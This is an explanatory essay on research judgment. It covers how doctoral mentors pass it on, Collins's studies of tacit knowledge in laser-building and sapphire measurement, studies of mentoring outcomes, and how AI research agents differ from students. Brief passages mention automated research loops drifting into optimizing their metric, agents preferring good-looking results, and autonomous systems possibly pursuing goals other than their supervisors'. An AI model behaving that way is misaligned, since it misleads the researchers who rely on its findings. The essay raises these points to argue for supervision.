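# The research judgment that human mentors supply and AI research agents still lack

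## What is research judgment, and how does a mentor supply it?

Research judgment is the ability to decide what to study, which experiment to run, which results to believe and when to stop, before anyone can check whether those choices are right. Scientists mostly acquire it by working for years under a mentor, meaning anyone who guides a less experienced researcher, such as a professor, a postdoctoral researcher or a senior colleague. This matters for AI because language models now do much of the technical work of research, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its own models, still lists judgment as a human advantage "for now".

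In The Scientist, Gaurav Ghag describes a result from graduate school that turned out to be an artefact of the procedure. Ghag studied granulins, proteins implicated in neurodegenerative disease, and kept a ready-to-use template for the frequent tests of whether they had folded. The data looked superb, and a paper in a high-impact journal seemed close. Then Ghag tried a second method, which indicated that the protein was unfolded. Ghag and the adviser, Vijayaraghavan Rangachari, went through every step of the experiment until Ghag noticed a decimal-point error in the template.

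Three questions can expose a mistake like this one. Does an independent method give the same answer? If not, at which step could the procedure have gone wrong? Would a mistake at that step produce the same promising result? None of these questions requires special knowledge of granulins, but a student who expects to publish the result has good reason not to ask them, so part of a mentor's job is to ask. Here Ghag both ran the second test and spotted the mistake, which is roughly what one would hope for from a student by the end of a doctorate.

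### The five parts of research judgment

Research judgment consists of choosing a problem, designing the next experiment, deciding how much evidence is enough, recognizing suspicious results, and abandoning a failing approach. A researcher can be good at some of these and poor at others.

Problem choice means deciding which question is both worth working on and feasible with the available means. An important question that no available instrument can help answer is as bad a choice as an easy one whose answer nobody needs. Researchers learn this skill slowly because it can take years to discover that a problem was a bad choice, whereas a bad experiment may be apparent within days.

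Designing the next experiment means tying a hypothesis to something observable that could count against it. *Common advice 3*, from a series of posts by a mentor of junior AI researchers, ranks this skill above all others in empirical work. An earlier post in the series, *My most common advice for junior researchers*, gives an example. Suppose someone believes that weaker language models fail at secret side tasks because they mention the task openly in their output. The researcher can quickly count how often phrases such as "hidden task" appear and check whether the models that write them get caught more often. The results could refute the idea before anyone builds a large study on it.

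The standard of sufficient evidence is how much proof, and of what kind, a researcher wants before believing or publishing something. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Graduate Student's Career* (2015) tells the story of a lab that lowers this standard, though its author, Phill Jones, admits to making up almost all of the details. A student has managed to extract the hoped-for effect from images of brain slices. A colleague points out that nobody could blind the samples (hide from the analyst which group each belonged to), then makes the effect disappear by slightly changing the analysis settings. The professor despairs, then proposes one new analysis after another until one preserves the result. Everyone in the room had recognised that the result was suspicious but let it through anyway, which is why recognition and the standard of evidence need separate names.

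A suspicious result is one whose size, direction or neatness suggests an error rather than a discovery. Reiter (2025), in *Do a sanity check on your experiments*, recalls two systems with identical performance, a coincidence odd enough to investigate. Reiter is suspicious in general because even well-tested commercial software has at least one bug in every hundred lines, and research code rarely gets that much testing. A sanity check is a quick test of whether a result can be right. The checks in *My most common advice for junior researchers* are mostly simple questions about the data, such as what a typical example looks like and how long the model's chains of reasoning are. The mentor once worked on a project where someone had accidentally left reasoning switched off. A language model that scores zero on the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes 1,023 moves, may understand the method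 but have refused to write out something so tedious, which only a person who reads the output will discover.

Deciding when to abandon a failing approach is hard because a dead end feels much like a temporary setback to the person working on it. In *Welcome to a PhD*, the immunologist Liston describes a long stretch of doubt in the middle of a doctorate and assures students that they will break through if they go back to the laboratory and push. That is often right, but sometimes the project can't be saved. A mentor who has seen several projects fail and several recover can compare the student's project with them.

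AI researchers often speak of "research taste" rather than research judgment. *TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring taste in language models, uses the term broadly enough to cover most of what judgment involves. It divides taste into strategic taste (choosing problems, noticing which anomalies deserve a closer look) and tactical taste (designing experiments, interpreting results). More commonly, the word means a knack for picking promising problems and experiments. A researcher with good taste in that narrower sense could still have published Ghag's folded protein.

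### How doctoral supervision works

A doctorate in the laboratory sciences is part school and part apprenticeship. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) describes biomedical programmes in which students take courses, try out laboratories in short stays called rotations, and then train under one or more faculty members. The professor who heads a laboratory is usually called the principal investigator.

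In a student's first years, the professor mostly chooses the problem. In *What else a PI should teach rotating grad students*, a column for the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, one laboratory head steers students away from risky, exploratory thesis projects and towards defined ones that will yield a publishable result whatever the outcome. The student can then practise the rest of research judgment on a question that is likely to produce a result. The same scientist plans a paper by laying out, in order, the figures it should contain.

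The routine after that is fairly uniform. At lab meetings, one member presents recent results and the whole group critiques them. Students also meet privately with the professor. The Henry Lab's *Graduate Student Training Philosophy* specifies a one-to-one meeting at least every two weeks or so, a written recap of action items within 48 hours, an orderly electronic notebook, and a first draft of the main paper written by the student. The mentor returns the draft with comments, usually more than once. Liston tells students not to spend long on the first draft because everyone's is rubbish.

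The time students get with their supervisor varies widely. Of 836 Belgian doctorate holders in F.R.S.-FNRS's *Supervision during PhD*, 178 had met their supervisor several times a week and 156 once a month. In a Nature (2025) survey of more than 3,700 doctoral students, about half said their supervisor spent less than an hour a week with them.

Much of the teaching therefore has to come from other people. Postdoctoral researchers, who hold a doctorate and work for some years in another scientist's laboratory, are often the nearest source of help at the bench. A postdoc or a student is usually the first author of a biomedical paper. According to ASBMB's *Unspoken rules and other things Ph.D. students need to know*, the first author did most of the physical work and data collection and developed the ideas with the principal investigator. A guide from the American Society for Cell Biology (ASCB)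 describes co-workers as a student's first critics. Fellow students also make it harder to hide mistakes. In eLife's *Lab Life*, a student who had found an error in a finished thesis told a friend before the supervisor heard about it, and knew from then on that hiding it was impossible.

Doctoral students become independent gradually. Late in the doctorate, they run the daily work, help train newcomers, and may need their supervisor mainly for help with thinking and writing. Companies also give people more independence as they gain experience. At Anthropic, new employees fix faults that others have described, more experienced ones get a goal and work out the method, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. According to Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* (2026), university training teaches students how to recognise a good question,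 which methods suit it, and which result needs more work before publication. Part of this is tacit knowledge, which people use without having written it down.

### What an AI research agent is

An AI research agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out research steps by itself. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, acts on some of that text by running code, fetching papers and storing notes. It then returns the output to the model, which produces the next step. This cycle can continue for hours or days.

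*Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation* (Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) covers AI research agents ranging from tools that write a single section with citations to systems that produce a whole paper, and warns against treating them as variants of one design. The AI Scientist, the system described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), produces whole papers. It generates ideas, searches the literature, plans and runs experiments, analyses the results, writes the manuscript and reviews it.

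By late 2026 this no longer takes special software. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, gave an off-the-shelf coding agent a long instruction document and a broad area, societal problems that can be studied with open data. The agent had twelve hours to propose questions, pick one, do the study on a laptop and draft a paper. A model from another company then reran the analysis and reviewed the draft, and the agent had two hours to revise. No person gave research advice during the runs. Fujimura distinguishes three decisions that earlier demonstrations had not separated: setting the research area, choosing the specific question, and selecting which outputs to show. In those demonstrations, people set the area and selected the outputs. In this study, the agent chose the question and Fujimura reported every evaluation run, so a person decided only the area.

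Inside the AI companies, agents work mostly on tasks that people give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The next target is an automated researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

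In a verifiable task, a program can score success. Anthropic, for instance, gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks, so the score depends only on running time and test results. Open-ended research needs someone to judge whether the answer is good, because no program can. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that an agent cannot rely on maximizing a score to choose its hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question, or recognize when to start over.

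The line between open-ended and verifiable tasks is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents investigate whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and describes this as an open-ended project that Claude ran end to end. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and Kirgis and colleagues classify the project as a verifiable task. Their classification seems better, because people had settled both the problem and the standard of sufficient evidence before the agents started. Adding a score to an open question also doesn't make it safe to hand over to agents. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, a paper on robot navigation, starts from the observation that automated research loops tend to drift into optimizing whatever metric they have and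 stop testing the hypothesis behind it.

Fields differ in how much checking they allow. Beneventano and colleagues place mathematics with a proof-checking program at one end, followed by research whose code and data anyone can rerun, then the physical sciences that depend on tools and instruments, and finally open empirical work in biology and medicine, where checks are weak, slow or outside the system. They also stress that critique is not verification. A model that reads a draft can flag a claim that looks unsupported, but finding out whether it is true takes data, code, a proof or an experiment. Criticising Ghag's prose, for example, would not have led a reviewer to the problem with the decimal point.

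### Where the comparison with students misleads

Scientists compare agents with students because they use them similarly. Data & Society reports that some researchers bounce ideas off an AI system, or have it try a proof or a doubtful direction. They say it is like working with a very good graduate student who answers in minutes instead of a week. The physicist Matthew Schwartz has supervised Claude in roughly this way. The comparison is useful because it draws attention to what the supervisor still does, but it also brings in assumptions that hold for students and may not hold for agents.

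A student accumulates corrections, so one who has lost a result to a bad template will distrust templates for the rest of their career. A deployed model normally carries nothing from one project to the next except the notes its scaffold keeps. In Fujimura's system, the lessons of each development run went into the next version of the instruction document, and the agent started each run in a workspace that held no evaluations of its earlier attempts.

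A student also has a reputation to lose. An agent has no career that a retraction could end, and no friend who knows about the mistake. But concern for a career can also lead people to accept bad work. In Jones's story, everyone accepted a bad analysis because the student's fellowship depended on the paper. An agent doesn't have that incentive, though its training may have given it some other reason to prefer a good-looking result.

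Mentors are least likely to examine their assumption that the student shares their goal, such as finding out whether a protein folds. In Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, advises viewing increasingly autonomous AI systems as an "alien mind" because nobody can assume that they share human values. A supervisor who accepts this has to check whether the system is pursuing a different goal, as well as checking for honest mistakes.

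The quantity of work also makes agents harder to supervise than students. An hour a week may be thin supervision for a student, but a student produces a limited amount of work in a week. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. If its researchers had done nothing but retrace their agents' steps, as Rangachari did with Ghag, they would have had a little over two and a half hours for each eight-hour day of agent work.

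## What do studies of laboratories show students learn from mentors but not from papers?

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, argued in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that no text could contain everything a mentor knows. If he was right, neither a student nor a language model could learn all of it by reading. In his view, skilled people follow rules that they mostly don't know, and the rules they can state are only maxims. In a passage reproduced in brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2020), Polanyi writes that maxims help only someone who can fit them into a practical knowledge of the art, and that they "cannot replace this knowledge". For example, "change one thing at a time" is a good maxim, but a beginner who follows it still has to decide which of forty possible things to change.

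Polanyi concluded that a craft passes from person to person by example. The apprentice watches and imitates the master, picking up rules that neither of them could state. Polanyi acknowledges, in a passage in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, that the apprentice must follow the master "uncritically", without being able to say why the master's way works. This is a problem for anyone who hopes mentors will teach scepticism, because someone who copies without analysing will copy bad habits along with good ones. Polanyi's argument therefore explains how judgment could pass between people, but it doesn't show that the judgment is sound.

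The sociologist Harry Collins applied the idea to laboratories, but in *The TEA Set* (1974) he insists that it covers theory too. A pupil can learn the algebra rule "change side, change sign" from a particular teacher in a particular week, but no teacher explains that *x* means the same in chalk as in ballpoint, and a list of all such unstated rules would be endless.

### Copying a laser

The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser is a carbon dioxide laser that runs at ordinary air pressure. In the late 1960s many laboratories were raising the pressure in gas lasers to get more power, but at high pressure the electric discharge tends to collapse into an arc instead of exciting the gas evenly. The TEA laser avoids this by using pulses too short for an arc to form, and it keeps the voltage manageable by sending the discharge across the laser's axis. A Canadian defence laboratory, which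 Collins calls Origin, had a working model early in 1968 and announced it two years later.

The laser made a good test case because it either works or doesn't. It also cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members. Collins later visited the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. Much had been published on the subject by then, but nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. The informant also needed to have built one. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who had all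 the details but hadn't built a laser.

In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes a laser whose circuit diagram shows a large capacitor connected to the top electrode. Someone working from the diagram naturally puts the heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead is then too long, its inductance (its opposition to rapid changes in current) is too high, and the laser fails. A visitor to the lab would have seen the metal frame that holds the capacitor close to the electrode.

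Contact could also help people avoid unnecessary precision. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations found the job impossible. But another British group had filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins thinks collaboration could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

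Some of this knowledge could have been written down but was kept secret. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article gives enough to show that you have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Competing laboratories answered visitors' questions truthfully but didn't volunteer what the visitors hadn't thought to ask. One later article did include scale drawings, machining instructions and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to build from it began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances, so even the best written instructions were never tested on their own. Collins also concedes that the field suited the thesis unusually well, because it was experimental and so new that few of its tricks had been part of anyone's training.

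### Measuring sapphire

The second study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), is about a measurement that for about twenty years only one group had managed to make. Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University reported that sapphire had an extremely high quality factor, or Q, a measure of how slowly a vibrating object loses energy. A vibration falls to half its amplitude in about 0.22 × Q divided by its frequency. Moscow's best Q was 400 million, which gives about 37 minutes for a crystal vibrating 40,000 times a second, roughly the frequency in the experiments Collins watched. (Collins writes that the ringing takes tens of years to die away, apparently because he read Q as a number of seconds.) Physicists building gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a high Q because they add less noise, but groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow got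 much lower values, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian results.

The experimenter hangs a sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread, pumps out the air, makes the crystal ring with an electric field, and tracks the decay of the ringing with a laser. Friction at the thread or the clamp, or with the remaining air, drains energy from the crystal, so mistakes nearly always make the measured Q too low.

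In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group tried 20 suspensions on it over three weeks without success. When they wrote to explain the problem, Checkhov looked in the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as promised. In June 1999, after another week together and about 90 hours in the laboratory, they measured a Q above 100 million, the first in the West. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the result at Stanford without any Russians present.

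Much of what the Glasgow group learned was technique. Checkhov hung the crystals on fine Chinese silk, where the group had used steel piano wire, and greased the silk by drawing it across the bridge of the nose or behind the ear. The group began to record in its notebooks whose grease was on the thread.

Other lessons are closer to research judgment. The Glasgow team had been pumping for two and a half hours before each measurement. Checkhov halved that time by making exploratory runs in a poorer vacuum, and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement. Checkhov also refused to accept a value just because several runs agreed, and would go on making tiny changes for days, where the Glasgow team had been tempted to stop after a morning of consistent results. This was the right standard of evidence for this measurement because nearly every mistake lowers Q, so runs may agree only because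 the same leak of energy was there each time.

The Glasgow team persisted through most of a year of failure because they had come to trust Checkhov after watching the Russians work. Collins argues that trust often has to come before a successful replication, as well as following from it. Here the trust was justified, but someone whose result was not real might also have made the excuse about the wrong piece of sapphire, and Collins remarks that in research on the paranormal the same sequence would almost count as disproof. The Glasgow team had better grounds for trust than Checkhov's manner, because a high Q broke no known law and was hard to produce by accident. Personal contact was also not the only way to succeed, since an Australian group reported briefly in July 1999 that it had replicated the result using tungsten wire.

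### The five kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins distinguishes at least five kinds of tacit knowledge that scientists can pass on by personal contact.

| Kind | Why papers lack it | Example | Could someone write it down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed knowledge | Scientists guard a trick, or the journal has no room for it | A poorer vacuum is good enough for exploratory runs | Yes |
| Mismatched salience | Writer and reader attend to different variables, so neither mentions the one that matters | The lead from the laser's capacitor must be short | Yes, once somebody notices the mismatch |
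| Ostensive knowledge | Only pointing, demonstrating or feeling conveys it | How much grease on the thread is enough | Only roughly |
| Unrecognized knowledge | The expert does the right thing without knowing that it matters | One laser worked because of its transformer's inductance, which people then thought insignificant | Not until someone discovers its importance |
| Uncognized or uncognizable knowledge | People have an ability without knowing how they exercise it | Forming acceptable sentences in one's native language | Disputed |

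The laser examples come from the earlier study, in which Collins didn't use these categories. The categories overlap in any case, since he puts the greasing of the thread under mismatched salience, ostensive knowledge and unrecognized knowledge.

Much of what papers leave out is missing because of secrecy, oversight or custom. One omission would be easy to fix if authors reported how hard the work was, as Collins proposes. In an invented example, the first result takes 17 months and around 165 runs, and each new sample after that takes about seven runs. The Glasgow group would have learned some of Checkhov's patience from figures like these. Someone who believes that people learn to ride a bicycle in one minute will give up after a few minutes of falling off. Scientists leave such numbers out because, under present conventions, admitting difficulty looks like weakness.

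The right amount of grease is harder to specify. A Glasgow physicist could look at the band it left on the crystal and judge that there wasn't quite enough, but couldn't describe how much was needed. Perhaps someone could measure it by weighing the thread before and after greasing. Collins expects that as people develop ready-made methods for the experiment, the whole procedure will depend less on such skills.

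Collins later defined tacit knowledge more strictly. Henry writes in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties* that Collins's book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* concentrates on separating what could in principle become wholly explicit from what must stay tacit, whereas Polanyi was more interested in the process of knowing. In *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, Collins and Evans describe tacit knowledge as something people can gain only through social interaction. By that definition, the vacuum trick was never tacit, because one sentence can convey it. The stricter definition is more useful for asking what a language model could learn by reading, because it excludes things that people merely neglected to write down.

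### Learning that experiments fail

Collins watched experienced physicists teach other experienced physicists. The Moscow and Glasgow groups already shared what Collins calls the language of science, so his study couldn't show how anyone acquires it. That requires studying students, as Sara Delamont and Paul Atkinson did in *Doctoring Uncertainty* (2001). A related chapter by Delamont, Atkinson and Parry, in *Appliance Science*, describes how doctoral students become scientists, mainly in biochemistry but also in physical geography and the environmental sciences.

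Undergraduates mostly do experiments that their teachers know will work, but doctoral students discover that their own normally don't. In *The Cycle of Doubt*, Woo and Walsh (2025) quote one of Delamont and Atkinson's cases, a student who spent two and a half years getting cells to express (produce) a protein, which was supposed to be the starting point of the doctorate. Delamont and Atkinson describe students learning to live with such setbacks as an ordinary part of research. Learning this affects judgment as well as morale, because a student who expects experiments to work is likely to think a failed one refutes the hypothesis or proves their own incompetence, when the problem may be a reagent.

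Woo and Walsh spent two years observing how people in two American materials science laboratories dealt with such failures. First, someone has to notice that something has gone wrong. Then they try to make sense of it, look for causes and remedies, and repeat the process until the procedure works or they move on to something else. Some researchers designed small side experiments solely to find the fault. Often they never identified the exact cause, and sometimes they weren't trying to.

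These researchers usually suspected themselves first. Only a handful of searches for the cause of a failure began with doubts about a published technique or a collaborator's materials. That order makes sense for beginners, whose own handling is probably the most likely cause. But Woo and Walsh point out that the habit can delay the discovery of false research. A student who blames every failure on clumsiness may spend months trying to reproduce a result that was never real. A mentor who has seen that happen can suggest questioning the paper sooner.

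It is less clear how often mentors get the chance to teach this part of judgment. In the laboratories Woo and Walsh observed, researchers shared useful information mainly with people who worked with the same materials and instruments, and they did most of their troubleshooting alone. Woo and Walsh are unsure whether researchers thought their problems were too specific to share or feared looking incompetent. Students seem to learn much of this judgment from their own failures.

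### What Nobel laureates said they gained

The best-known evidence that great scientists pass on more than technique comes from the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman. In *Scientific Elite* (1977), she traced the careers of the American Nobel laureates who won prizes from 1907 to 1972 and interviewed 41 of the 56 then living in the United States. Merton drew on her interviews in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) and gave an early count, in which 34 of 55 American laureates had worked, when young, under scientists who also won the prize.

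According to Merton, the masters passed on techniques and information, but more importantly, they passed on the norms and values that govern significant research. Almost all the laureates stressed finding problems as well as solving them, and they typically said they had acquired their sense of what makes a problem important during their training. One recalled a chemist who steered students away from "endless detail" and from work that only improved accuracy. Another had learned in a European laboratory that an unimportant experiment is at least as difficult as an important one.

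Students also learned when not to publish. Seymour Benzer said the biologist Max Delbrück saved him from going "down the biochemical drain". Delbrück had written to Benzer's wife asking her to tell him to stop writing so many papers, and Benzer took the advice.

In *Teaching the Unteachable*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a similar division of labour from the mentor's side. His apprentice was already better than he was at mathematical proof, but came from competitions, where somebody else decides which problems matter. Yudkowsky told the apprentice, "I'm still doing ninety percent of the steering." The essay doesn't report whether the apprentice learned to steer.

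These recollections call for caution. Zuckerman interviewed laureates, so students who absorbed the same taste from the same masters and then achieved little are missing. Memory is also unreliable. Collins quotes a theoretical physicist who says that many people forget within six months who suggested an idea to them, and argues that asking scientists directly where their tacit knowledge came from cannot work. Zuckerman's laureates were answering a similar question decades later. In an interview for Web of Stories, a scientist urges young people to work with a master because books do not teach the craft of research, then admits to being unable to say what the craft consists of. Polanyi would predict this, but it also makes the claim very hard to check.

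The numbers have the same weakness. Merton reports that six universities produced 22% of American doctorates in the physical and biological sciences but 69% of the doctorate holders who later became laureates. Talented students went where the famous scientists were, and the famous scientists chose among them. *Social stratification in science*, by Bukodi, Goldthorpe and Steinberg, recounts that Zuckerman described this as "bilateral associative selection", in which masters and apprentices pick each other. The historian Elisabeth Crawford asked whether the pattern was peculiar to the United States. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay added that a laureate's student gets better equipment, stronger recommendations and a field in which prizes are more likely.

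Family trees of scientists are weak evidence that students inherit judgment from their mentors. Tol (2024), in *The Nobel Family*, found that 696 of 727 laureates belong to a single academic tree. But a tree can connect two people through a teacher many generations back, and the figure means little unless we know how many ordinary professors belong to the same tree.

One of Merton's laureates complicates the idea that students get their taste from mentors. Early in their career, this scientist was assigned a chemical analysis that could not fail, because the method was well established. The future laureate chose instead to work on something about which nothing was known, and made a major contribution there. An earlier mentor may have taught the student the confidence to refuse, or the student may have already had it. Finding out would require comparing equally promising students who went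 to different mentors, and neither Zuckerman's interviews nor Collins's fieldwork provides that comparison.

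## Does mentoring measurably improve research, and whose mentoring?

Students of good scientists tend to do well, for at least three possible reasons. The mentor may teach them judgment. Able students who would have succeeded anywhere may end up with good mentors (selection). Or the mentor may provide access to money, introductions and recommendation letters. All three could have contributed to the success of Zuckerman's laureates, and most later studies also have trouble telling them apart.

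Student mentoring in general has modest measured benefits. *Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence*, a study of a mentoring programme for women undergraduates, cites a meta-analysis of 166 studies in which having a mentor correlated with academic success at 0.19 and with dropping out at −0.11. The first correlation accounts for less than 4% of the variation between students. Academic success is very different from research judgment, so studies that score students' research or follow scientists through their careers are more useful.

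### Scoring what students write

Feldon, Litson and colleagues come closest to measuring judgment directly, in *Postdocs’ Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students’ Skill Development*. They recruited 336 students who began doctorates in the biological sciences at 53 American universities in autumn 2014, and analysed data from 297 of them. Each year for four years, the students submitted a piece of research writing, such as a draft paper or thesis proposal, that nobody else had edited. Two blind raters scored it from 0 to 3.25 on each of 12 skills, and their scores agreed closely.

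Several of the 12 skills are parts of research judgment. The raters looked for testable hypotheses, suitable controls and replication, conclusions based on the results, alternative explanations, and awareness of the study's limitations. The rubric has no item for whether the question was worth asking or for knowing when to give up. It also leaves out bench skills, as the paper acknowledges.

The scores of roughly half the students stayed flat or declined slightly over the four years. About 35% improved steadily, and 13% got worse before getting better. This suggests that a few years in a laboratory don't reliably produce judgment. But the scores may understate how much students improved, because 57% were missing by the fourth year and a hurried thesis proposal may not show what its author can do.

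To find out what distinguished the students who improved, the researchers asked all the students in their second year who in the laboratory took part in each of ten activities, from discussing the field's current ideas to collecting data. Students whose postdocs took part in discussions had 4.2 times the odds of being on the rising path. Between the third and fourth years, the odds of a favourable move between skill groups were 5.1 times as high where postdocs took part in discussions, and 4.5 times as high where senior students did. None of the principal investigator's activities predicted improvement, and neither did the amount or quality of students' contact with faculty.

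The paper overstates these odds ratios by describing students as four or five times "as likely" to improve. If 20% of students improved steadily in laboratories where postdocs kept quiet, an odds ratio of 4.2 would mean that about 51% did in the other laboratories, or two and a half times the share. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around 4.2 runs from 1.6 to 11.1. The analysis tested 78 predictors, although it corrected for testing that many.

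Postdocs' participation in conversations about the ideas of the field predicted students' improvement. Simply having postdocs in the laboratory did not, and neither did postdocs' involvement in designing experiments or developing controls, which the survey asked about separately. Students may learn to argue about evidence by listening to people slightly ahead of them do it, or a laboratory where postdocs talk freely may be a better place to learn for some other reason.

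The null result for principal investigators is weaker evidence than it looks. If nearly every professor takes part in discussions, a statistical model has little variation from which to detect a benefit. Professors also hire the postdocs and set the tone of the meetings, so some of the benefit credited to postdocs may come from the professors. The paper also cites an earlier study in which students who wrote papers with a faculty mentor improved in certain research skills.

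Selection is a problem here too, because nobody assigned students to laboratories at random. Earlier work by the same group found that small differences in skill at the start of a doctorate were associated with different rates of improvement later. If slightly stronger students tend to join laboratories where postdocs talk more, the postdocs will appear to improve students' skills even if they have no effect.

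Students' own accounts fit the idea that colleagues do much of the teaching. In *Biomedical Ph.D. Students Enrolled in Two Elite Universities in the United Kingdom and the United States*, 26 of 32 students said they had learned their experimental techniques mainly from postdocs or more senior students. Feldon and colleagues interviewed 82 of their participants, and nearly half described postdocs as valued mentors or instructors. Hands-on instruction was the most common theme, closely followed by professional and academic feedback. But the interviews show only that students value this help, and students are poor judges of their own progress.

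Mentors may not judge their students' research skills much better than the students do. *Faculty mentors’, graduate students’, and performance-based assessments of students’ research skill development* (Feldon, Maher and colleagues, 2014) compared students' and faculty mentors' views of the students' skills with independent ratings of the students' written proposals. In most cases the student and the mentor named different strengths and weaknesses. A later article in The Journal of Higher Education, *The relationship between undergraduate research*, cites the study as a reason to treat even faculty ratings as suspect. This matters because how much freedom a trainee gets usually depends on the mentor's impression. However, written proposals are only one kind of evidence, and a mentor who has watched a student for two years may know things that a rater can't see.

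Only an experiment can remove selection completely, and *Biomedical doctoral students’ research practices when facing dilemmas* reports two randomised trials. Students read short invented scenarios and chose whether to follow a detrimental research practice. Reading about a postdoc's experience made almost no difference, with 43% choosing the detrimental practice compared with 45% of the control group. When the scenario included a supervisor who didn't object, 40% chose it, compared with 29% without one. This difference was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a large one. Students read only a few lines about an imaginary supervisor, so the trials provide little evidence about the effects of years of mentoring.

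### Following students through their careers

Databases of who trained whom let researchers study thousands of careers at once. But these studies count outcomes such as prizes and the number of students a scientist goes on to train, rather than measuring skill directly.

Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, studied 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. They measured each mathematician's "fecundity", the number of students trained over a whole career. Fecundity correlated strongly with publications and was much higher among members of the US National Academy of Sciences. To test whether mentors mattered, they built 1,000 randomised family trees for comparison, which kept each mathematician's graduation date and number of students but shuffled who had trained whom. In these trees, any link between a mentor's fecundity and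 a student's could arise only by chance.

In the real mentoring tree, the students of mathematicians who trained fewer than three students went on to train 37% more students than expected. When a mentor trained ten or more, students from the first third of the mentor's career trained 29% more than expected, and students from the last third trained 31% fewer than expected.

A busy mentor may spend less time on each student as the years go by, which would be a teaching effect. But the paper also suggests that ambitious students might seek out these mathematicians early in the mentor's career, and less ambitious students might do so later. The data fit both explanations. Mathematics has one advantage, according to R&D World (2010), because mentors aren't usually co-authors on their students' papers, so a student's success doesn't directly add to the mentor's record. Amaral concluded in the same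 article that mentorship "clearly" plays a role, which is more than the paper established. The Scientist's *New scientists, better mentors?* quotes an outside researcher who doubted that counting trainees captures everything in a mentoring relationship.

Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) compared the doctoral and postdoctoral mentors of 18,856 life-science researchers in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*. About 60% of these trainees never trained anyone themselves, which the team took as a sign that they had left independent research. A trainee's odds of staying in academia and training others rose by 8.9% for each additional person per decade that their postdoctoral mentor trained. The doctoral mentor's record had a smaller effect.

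The postdoctoral mentor in Liénard's data is the head of the laboratory where a researcher does a postdoc, usually a professor, whereas the postdocs in Feldon's study are junior colleagues in the laboratory where a student does a PhD. So the two studies don't confirm each other, and Liénard's team did not measure the influence of colleagues.

Liénard and colleagues also compared the language of the mentors' and trainees' abstracts, leaving out papers they had written together. Trainees did better when their two mentors worked on dissimilar things and their own work resembled both. The researchers favour the explanation that these trainees combined two sets of ideas, but note that they might also have had two separate circles of contacts to help them find a job. In *A genealogical approach to academic success*, Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020) studied the careers of over 95,000 scientists,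 mainly in mathematics and neighbouring parts of physics and chemistry. They found that having several supervisors helped on average, but having supervisors from different specialties made both great success and complete failure more likely.

Liénard and colleagues tested two forms of selection that might explain trainees' success: moving from a less prolific mentor to a more prolific one, and moving into a thriving subfield. Neither improved the model's predictions. But these tests don't rule out the main concern, which is that the head of a popular laboratory can read a postdoctoral applicant's papers and letters before choosing, and may well choose someone who would have succeeded anyway. The database also has smaller problems, because volunteers supply the entries, and neuroscientists and Americans are overrepresented.

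*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) is the most ambitious attempt to deal with selection using career records. It covers 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. The researchers matched mentors who later won a scientific prize with mentors who never did but who looked the same before the prize on 11 measures, including citations, publications, number of students and university rank. They argue that students choosing between such mentors could not have known which one had the hidden talent. Among the future winners' students, the analysis included only those who graduated before the prize.

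Those students were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize as students of the matched mentors, and 4.4 times as likely to enter the National Academy of Sciences. After adjustment for other differences, the estimates fell to 2.1 and 1.4. The model may adjust for too much, because it holds constant the student's citations and number of co-authors, which a good mentor could have improved.

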